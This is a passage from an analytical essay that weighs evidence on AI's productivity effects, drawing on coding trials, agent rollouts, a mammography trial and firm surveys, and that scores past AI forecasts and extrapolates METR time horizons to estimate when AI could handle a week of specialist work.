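The customer-support figure comes from a staged rollout at one company, not a randomised trial. The 56% comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which programmers built a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. The models' training data probably contained many such servers, and few programmers are paid to write one. The 26% is more relevant because it comes from trials at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture, that covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work. In those trials, senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

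This fits METR's first result better than the averages suggest, because AI gave novices something close to an experienced colleague's knowledge, which the people METR tested already had. All of these studies used chatbots, code-suggestion tools or early agents, so they don't measure how much today's agents help an expert.

Trials of newer tools suggest that the time saved depends on the kind of task as well as the user's experience. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), product managers saved time on the simpler design tasks, but professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. Designers may be able to finish a simple screen by hand faster than they can explain it to the AI.

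Saving time on a task now can also make later work take longer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computing students. Students with agents got more done, but they understood their code less well and had more trouble when they had to extend it. A trial that ended with the first task would have recorded only the higher output.

### Rollouts of agents in 2026

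Some of the best evidence on newer agents comes from companies that gave them to staff without running a controlled trial. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. The study used data on engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what the adopters would have produced without agents. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (uncertainty range 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for all four months of the study. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is what agents added beyond those tools.

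Engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so those with a busy spring ahead might have been the most likely to try one. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no gain, as expected. That makes the result more credible, but pull requests vary in size and value. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

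The 24% is similar to METR's result for its original developers, whose tasks took 18% less time, enough to complete 22% more of them in the same hours (1/0.82). Neither study is conclusive, but both suggest that by early 2026 agents were making experienced programmers roughly a fifth to a quarter more productive, far less than the threefold gain in speed that people were reporting.

More pull requests also create more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had each grown several times faster than those gains.

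### A trial of AI in breast-cancer screening

Counting completed tasks isn't enough where mistakes can kill. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, is a good model of the evidence needed. It tested a specialised system that reads breast X-rays, not a language model, so its result doesn't show whether ChatGPT can read a scan.

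A trial randomly assigned women to have their scans read by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with help from AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. These matter because they include tumours that screening missed, and a system could save a lot of reading time while missing more tumours. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could easily be due to chance, since such cancers are rare even among 106,000 women, but it is reassuring that the number didn't rise.

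Few trials of language models follow the models' mistakes in this way. An equivalent trial for legal advice would randomly assign clients to lawyers with or without AI, then wait to see whose contracts ended up in court. This would take years, and the model would be obsolete by the end, but the trial could still test how lawyers work with AI, including who checks what.

### Seventeen times the code, a third more releases

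Programmers can write much more code without their companies selling much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

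| Measure | Multiple of what developers produced before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release, and extra code is of little use if reviewers have no more time. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. The lower this number, the less an increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other.

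A simplified version of their model shows how strict the limit is. Let *c* be the amount of code and *r* the amount of human review, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*c*^(−3) + ½*r*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code written and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much code, or an unlimited amount, it rises by 26%. After the first doubling, almost the only way to get more output is to speed up review.

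The gain was smaller still for users. More new apps appeared in the big app stores after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a while to find them. The app-store data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a tool for twelve accountants, which could be worth a lot.

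Anthropic's staff may be an extreme case of the same pattern. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. On the company's index of benchmarks, its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power and waiting for training runs to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the company.

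A near-doubling is still a very large effect for a whole company, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors.

### What executives report

Most companies are far from this. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although most of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. Rai, in *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*, puts the average gain at about 0.29% over those three years. If all of that gain came from the other 11% of firms, their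 average gain was about 2.6%.

Large savings on single tasks can add up to little across a whole company. Suppose programmers make up a tenth of a company's staff and spend a third of their time writing code. If AI halves that time, the company saves 1.7% of its working hours, and it sells more only if the programmers use those hours for something customers want.

The executives may also have missed small gains, since few could separate a 1% effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that the British panel's figures for sales and employment closely matched company accounts, so the executives know their own numbers, but accounts don't record which sales are due to AI. The survey also ended before most of the 2026 models came out. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

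Finance chiefs, whose job is to know their company's figures, reported larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them. When asked directly, they estimated on average that AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But their estimates of how much AI had changed their revenue and number of employees imply smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

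Surveys that ask staff and companies separately find the same gap. The Work AI Institute's survey of office workers found that 75% of individuals reported higher productivity, but only 13% of organisations saw significant business gains, according to the Los Angeles Times. Loran (2026) reports in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* that 37% of companies see the gain in their profits. "Significant business gains" is a stricter measure than feeling more productive, so some of the gap comes from the difference between the questions.

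### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Many articles about disappointing results cite a figure from MIT, but they disagree about what it measures. ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* says that 95% of AI pilots "failed to deliver productivity gains", while Klement, in *High hopes*, writes that 95% of businesses got "zero returns from AI". These claims differ because a pilot can fail at a business that profits from AI elsewhere, and a tool can save time without earning money.

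*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences and a review of about 300 public AI projects. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. It counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit.

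The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded, a fairly ordinary result for new business software. The report gave a success rate of about 40% for general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It wasn't based on a trial and didn't measure how much time anyone saved, and its sample was small and unrepresentative. The 95% figure is some evidence that companies struggled to build their own AI tools in early 2025, but it isn't evidence that AI fails at 95% of what people use it for.

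### Output per hour and young people's jobs

If AI were already making most workers much more productive, national statistics should show it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The productivity statistics make a large effect from AI unlikely, but they fit a small effect or none about equally well. In a 2023 forecast cited by Yotzov and colleagues, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. If that whole effect had arrived, everything else would have contributed only 0.6 points, which is unlikely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years, on a measure that also counts capital.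 That is less than a tenth of a point a year, which would be too small to detect in a figure that changes by more than that from one quarter to the next.

Employment figures could show an effect earlier, because a company can stop hiring before it reorganises anything. Researchers have focused on young workers, who do many of the routine tasks that AI handles best. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. An earlier Stanford estimate, which allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, was 16%.

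Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and estimated effects close to zero on pay and employment, though only up to 2024.

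Even a clear fall in hiring wouldn't prove that AI does the work well. Managers may hire fewer people because they expect AI to do the work soon, and then find that it doesn't. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and modest growth at small ones.

### The productivity J-curve

Optimists explain the weak company and national figures with the "productivity J-curve" that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021, in which a major new technology first seems to lower productivity and later raises it. Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they benefit from the technology, and accounts mostly record these changes as a cost, although they create something valuable.

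Suppose the electric-bicycle company has 100 employees and sells €20 million worth of bicycles a year. It takes ten people off their usual work for a year to organise its data, rewrite its procedures and teach colleagues to use agents. Sales fall to €18 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though nobody is working less. Two years later, the ten are back at their usual work and the new procedures help the company sell €23 million worth of bicycles a year, 15% more than at the start.

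Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. John Graham, who co-wrote the finance survey, sees a shorter delay with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the gains finance chiefs reported for 2025 closely match the gains implied by their revenue forecasts for 2026, which suggests a lag of about a year. But the same executives supplied both figures, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to reflect the gains a year later.

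The J-curve also depends on large hidden investments, and most firms don't seem to be making them. In the finance survey, the median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee. Staff time would add to that, but the budget looks more like one for subscriptions than for a reorganisation. For such a firm, the simpler explanation is that it hasn't yet used AI for much.

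Without a deadline, people can use the theory to excuse any disappointing result. In 2017, economists were already using a similar delay to explain why AI hadn't shown up in the statistics, although AI was very different then. The finance chiefs' forecasts provide one deadline, because they imply productivity gains of more than 2% in finance and other skilled services in 2026. If the accounts for that year show no gains close to that size, and the same executives then push their forecasts back to 2027, the explanation will be much less convincing.

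A comparison between firms would be a stronger test. If the J-curve is right, companies that spent heavily on training and redesigning their work in 2024 should have faster growth in sales per employee by 2027 than similar companies that only bought subscriptions. If they don't, that would count against the J-curve and in favour of Demirer and colleagues' explanation, that human bottlenecks absorb most of the gain however long a firm waits.

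## Checking past forecasts against what happened

The finance chiefs will learn how accurate their 2026 forecasts were once their accounts for the year are done. Many earlier forecasts about AI have already reached their deadlines, and the size of their errors gives some idea of how far to trust new ones.

### How to score a forecast

Checking a forecast starts with the forecaster's original wording and its date, because predictions often get bolder as other people repeat them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought 2025 would be the year fully autonomous AIs entered the workforce. But in his January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote only that the first agents might join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce.

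The next step is to decide what would have counted as success. Altman was right if one company paying for one agent is enough, but wrong if agents had to do whole jobs without supervision. The fairest test is probably the second clause of his forecast, about what companies produce.

The next step is to look up the outcome. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* that a March 2025 survey of more than 40 customers of AI agents found that nearly half had problems with reliability. Around the end of 2025, 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues still saw no effect of AI on sales per employee. Programmers had started to rely on agents by then, but most companies' output had not noticeably changed, so the forecast was too early.

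Finally, record the direction and size of the error. For anything that grows fast, it helps to convert the error into time. If a quantity doubles every *D* months, a forecast of *F* and an outcome of *A* are

*D* × log₂(*F*/*A*)

months apart. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecast that is twice too high is only 3.6 months early.

It is too early to score some forecasts. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows the predictions in one well-known scenario, marks these "Not Yet Testable" so that they count neither for nor against the forecaster.

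### Ten forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The forecasts below come from company leaders, independent researchers, and people who expected slow progress or a slowdown. The oldest is from a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews that tournament. The revenue forecast is the median answer in a survey of 421 people, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published her forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The forecast of slower growth comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 article on METR's chart.

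| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Far too low |
| Winter 2024–25 | Survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earning $16 billion a year by December 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| Early 2025 | Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Mainly in programming | Too early |
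| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Not reached | Too early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5%, and about 81% by December | At least six months early |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy: about a decade to AGI | Open until 2035 | No score yet |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met | Met, on its own definition |
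| January 2026 | Cotra: 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Slightly low |
| February 2026 | Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Nearly four times too high so far |
| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons*: growth slows in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 | Still open |

These are prominent forecasts, not a random sample, so counting how many were right would mean little.

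Amodei's forecast was too early even for companies that build AI. In autumn 2026, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, short of the 90% he had expected across all software. Even a 90% share would have shown more about how much code AI drafts than about how much work people delegate to it.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI's work slop in late October 2025 and thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) was a decade away. By December, after trying new coding agents, he was comparing their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* Both views could be right, since agents could transform programming many years before AI can do most other work. But his mood changed so much in about two months that neither statement is a good guide to what agents could do at the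 time.

Many others became more pessimistic in the second half of 2025, when forecasts of AGI moved later than they had been before the first reasoning models appeared, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought early in 2026 that AI development was in a slump, but publicly withdrew that view about two months later.

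Predictions of a plateau have done badly on METR's tasks. One sceptic predicted in 2025 that models would fall behind the old seven-month doubling time before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, far ahead of that trend. *METR Time Horizons* made the more moderate prediction that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by reward), because they could no longer scale it up so quickly. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. No slowdown has appeared yet, but the prediction has another year to run.

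### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over programming at AI companies early in 2027, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

The scenario describes faster progress than its authors expected. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median date for this rapid acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028, and some co-authors had later dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so somewhat slower progress would not surprise them.

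In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace overall. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in. Most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI would be like, such as agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled real tasks, were on pace.

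The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but actual scores rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The weighting also affects the figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

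To revise a forecast date, we can divide the time from publication to the forecast event by the observed pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has rapid acceleration starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. At 75%, they become 28 months, which moves it to August 2027. Changing the uncertain average by ten percentage points therefore moves the date by four months, before allowing for any change of pace.

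The pace on one important measure did seem to change. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated in November 2026, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

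That is a serious error if METR's estimate is right, but METR considers a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one plausible. The error also concerns how fast one company improves its models, and we can't infer much from that about when those models will be dependable at office work.

The scenario looks much too optimistic about task length. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, expected a model progressing at the scenario's speed to have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Even if that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 14 hours by the end of December. Naam argues, based on OpenAI's and Google's usage records, that real performance is lower still.

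The authors have changed their dates often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The authors shortened their forecasts again because of the November evidence. Their forecasts are unusually easy to grade because they publish these changes. But when careful forecasters move a date by more than a year in a single quarter, nobody should treat such a date as accurate to within a year.

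### A first guess that beat its correction

In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, and extending the doubling rate since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised that figure because growth might have sped up.

Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and Cotra decided she had been far too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them.

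In November, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 27 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Cotra's January forecast was too low by less than three weeks of progress, and her February forecast was too high by almost seven months. The comparison is rough, because METR tested only public models and had changed its tasks from the kind Cotra had in mind. Most of a month also remains in the forecast period. So far, though, the January forecast, which adjusted the trend slightly, has been much more accurate than the February one, which relied on the impression left by one remarkable model.

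Her forecast about mathematics was less successful. In January she listed five things she thought AI wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. OpenAI's October results, nearly all from a single prompt, include solutions to major open problems. Her lists also include everyday jobs, which are harder to score. She expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100, and planned to rely on knowledgeable friends' judgement where testing was difficult.

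### OpenAI's automated research intern

A company can set itself a deadline without saying exactly what would meet it. In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the first goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

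On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This wording fits the job title, since human interns also work under direction, but the March article said "autonomous", so its readers would have expected less supervision.

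The definition specifies the field (research) and the level of use (supervised delegation) but not a success rate. A system that finished one in ten of these tasks would meet it, and so would one that finished nine in ten.

Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and at least one support team had stopped holding its regular sessions. These changes suggest that agents were solving real problems, but they don't show that agents could finish a job lasting several days. Even on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved human help, and high-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output.

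OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition, but not by a stricter one, such as finishing most half-day tasks without help. Even in October, agents managed only 35% of those. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade, and that nobody outside can check the work. OpenAI did publish its caveats along with the claim, which many companies don't do.

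The same problem will come up in March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the later goal as "a whole research lab in a data center". Unless OpenAI says beforehand which tasks such a lab must finish and how often, it could again define the goal after seeing what its system can do.

### Sixteen years of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record than AI agents. In 2010, Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of driverless cars, and Lee won when it came due in March 2026. Over those sixteen years, the cars went from demonstrations to a working service in some cities, but they did not replace ordinary driving.

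Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take the wheel. Ten years later Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, Arizona. It opened them to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Waymo has since expanded to more cities, but most car trips still have a human driver.

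Much of that time went into dealing with rare failures. A demonstration needs only one good drive, but a service needs almost every drive to be good, including those with a fallen cyclist or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Lazzaro reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the same point about AI agents in 2025, saying that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps makes the result effectively random.

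If the risk of error is the same at every step, raising the success rate on such a job from 50% to 99% means cutting the error rate about 70-fold, from one in about 7,200 steps to one in about 500,000. Each remaining kind of error is also rarer and harder to find than the last.

One serious failure can also undo years of progress. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

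The comparison with self-driving cars is most useful for unattended delegation where mistakes are expensive, such as letting an agent order €400,000 worth of bicycles. It is much less useful for drafting and supervised delegation, because an agent can redo a spreadsheet before anyone uses it, while a car gets only one attempt at a junction. Car makers were also selling lane-keeping and automatic braking, with the driver still responsible, long before anyone sold driverless rides, so the slow arrival of robotaxis was a poor measure of how much computers could help drivers.

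### Whether forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate use

Epoch AI quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of a common view that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. A stronger version of this view is that people underestimate future test scores and overestimate future everyday use. Forecasting panels test this better than famous predictions do, because many people answer the same question with a fixed deadline.

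The 2022 tournament strongly supports the part about test scores. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On three language-model benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

A newer panel was also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so almost all the growth experts expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

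The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came much closer on most test scores.

| Question | Value when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
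| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the scores for mathematics and programming to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was open, which made the starting values out of date. Most of the respondents worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they overestimated only one of the five test scores. Forecasting one year ahead instead of three probably explains much of their advantage over the 2022 panel.

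The part of the pattern about everyday use has weaker support. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts were too optimistic, but both men run companies that sell AI, so their errors may reflect what they had to gain. Revenue, the panel's closest measure of use, was almost twice the forecast. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they forecast to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest is a real underestimate by forecasters who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

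Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much work they can hand over to it. A company can buy subscriptions years before it gains much from them. Revenue also doesn't always beat forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. When *How did Leopold do* scored his forecast a few months before that deadline, the best figure was $60 billion a year.

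Some forecasts reverse the pattern. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey and badly underestimated revenue. Experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, which is a form of real use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about two.

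The pattern holds best for forecasts of test scores several years ahead and for promises that agents will soon work alone. It doesn't justify raising every benchmark forecast and lowering every forecast of use.

The 2022 tournament suggests a simpler correction, because across all its subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the trend. Forecasters did badly, for example, on green technology, which companies have to build and sell at a price customers will pay. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024, but facilities captured only 0.01 million.

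A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. The tournament participants who were most and least accurate on short-term questions, such as next year's test scores, held similar views about the risks humanity faces by 2100.

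## Turning the evidence into dates

Since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament struggled to beat the existing trend, the trend is a sensible place to start. The calculation takes one line, but choosing the inputs is harder, because AI's time horizon on METR's tasks is many times longer than its horizon on the tasks that AI companies' staff give it.

### Counting the doublings

If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

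months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 21 months at seven months per doubling.

The target here is for AI to complete tasks that would take a person 40 hours, with an 80% success rate. A manager would want roughly that before giving AI a week's work and checking the result. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 4 hours in spring 2026. The target is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings away.

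METR's newest readings are higher. Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, it is now nearly 7 hours. But OpenAI's records of real use imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October.

| Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
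| 4 hours (METR's tasks, May 2026) | 3.6 months | 12 months | May 2027 |
| 4 hours (METR's tasks, May 2026) | 7 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| Nearly 7 hours (estimate, November 2026) | 3.6 months | 9 months | August 2027 |
| Nearly 7 hours (estimate, November 2026) | 7 months | 18 months | May 2028 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 3.6 months | 26 months | December 2028 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 5 months | 36 months | October 2029 |
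| 16 minutes (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 7 months | 51 months | January 2031 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's records, October 2026) | 18.5 months | 11 years | late 2037 |

The same target can therefore be six months or eleven years away. The growth rate matters more the further off the target is. The slower of METR's two rates adds nine months to the estimate when the starting point is nearly 7 hours, and more than two years when it is 16 minutes.

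The last row is based on the 80% horizon continuing to grow as slowly as it did in OpenAI's records between March and October. It deserves little weight because the evidence for that growth rate is very limited. The 50% horizon in the same records is a better guide to the pace. It doubled about every five months, which gives a date of October 2029.

### Newcomers' hours and specialists' hours

The benchmark dates and the field dates partly measure different things. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled newcomer, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. So a job that takes a specialist 40 hours might take one of METR's testers 400. Going from nearly 7 hours to 400 takes 5.9 doublings, or 21 months at the fast pace, which moves the benchmark date from August 2027 to August 2028. That is only four months before the date from OpenAI's records.

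The field date may also be slightly too late. Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, work that takes a human 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than work that takes 2 minutes. If that is also true of OpenAI's requests, going from 16 minutes to 30 would take almost no improvement, which would bring the date forward by about three months at the fast pace. The two dates agree closely partly by luck, since ten is the top of the range for specialists. But their agreement suggests that 2027 is too early for a week of specialist work, even if growth stays fast.

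Measurement errors have a fairly small effect on the dates. METR (2026) estimated that uncertain task lengths may inflate the leading models' 50% horizons, and that the true values could be about 30% lower. That difference is half a doubling, or about two months. ErnestScribbler's larger error, a factor of 2.3 in the horizons, would shift the dates by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

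A different field or a stricter success rate changes the date much more. Each tenfold reduction in the horizon delays the date by 12 months at the fast pace or 23 at the slow one, and METR expects horizons to differ at least tenfold between fields. Nobody has measured a horizon for market reports. If it were a hundred times shorter than the one for software, AI would reach the same standard for market reports two to four years later.

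The electric-bicycle company might reasonably want a success rate of 95% rather than 80%. That adds 2.1 doublings if the risk of failure is constant and about 2.6 on METR's logistic curve, which means another eight or nine months at the fast pace and 15 to 18 at the slow one.

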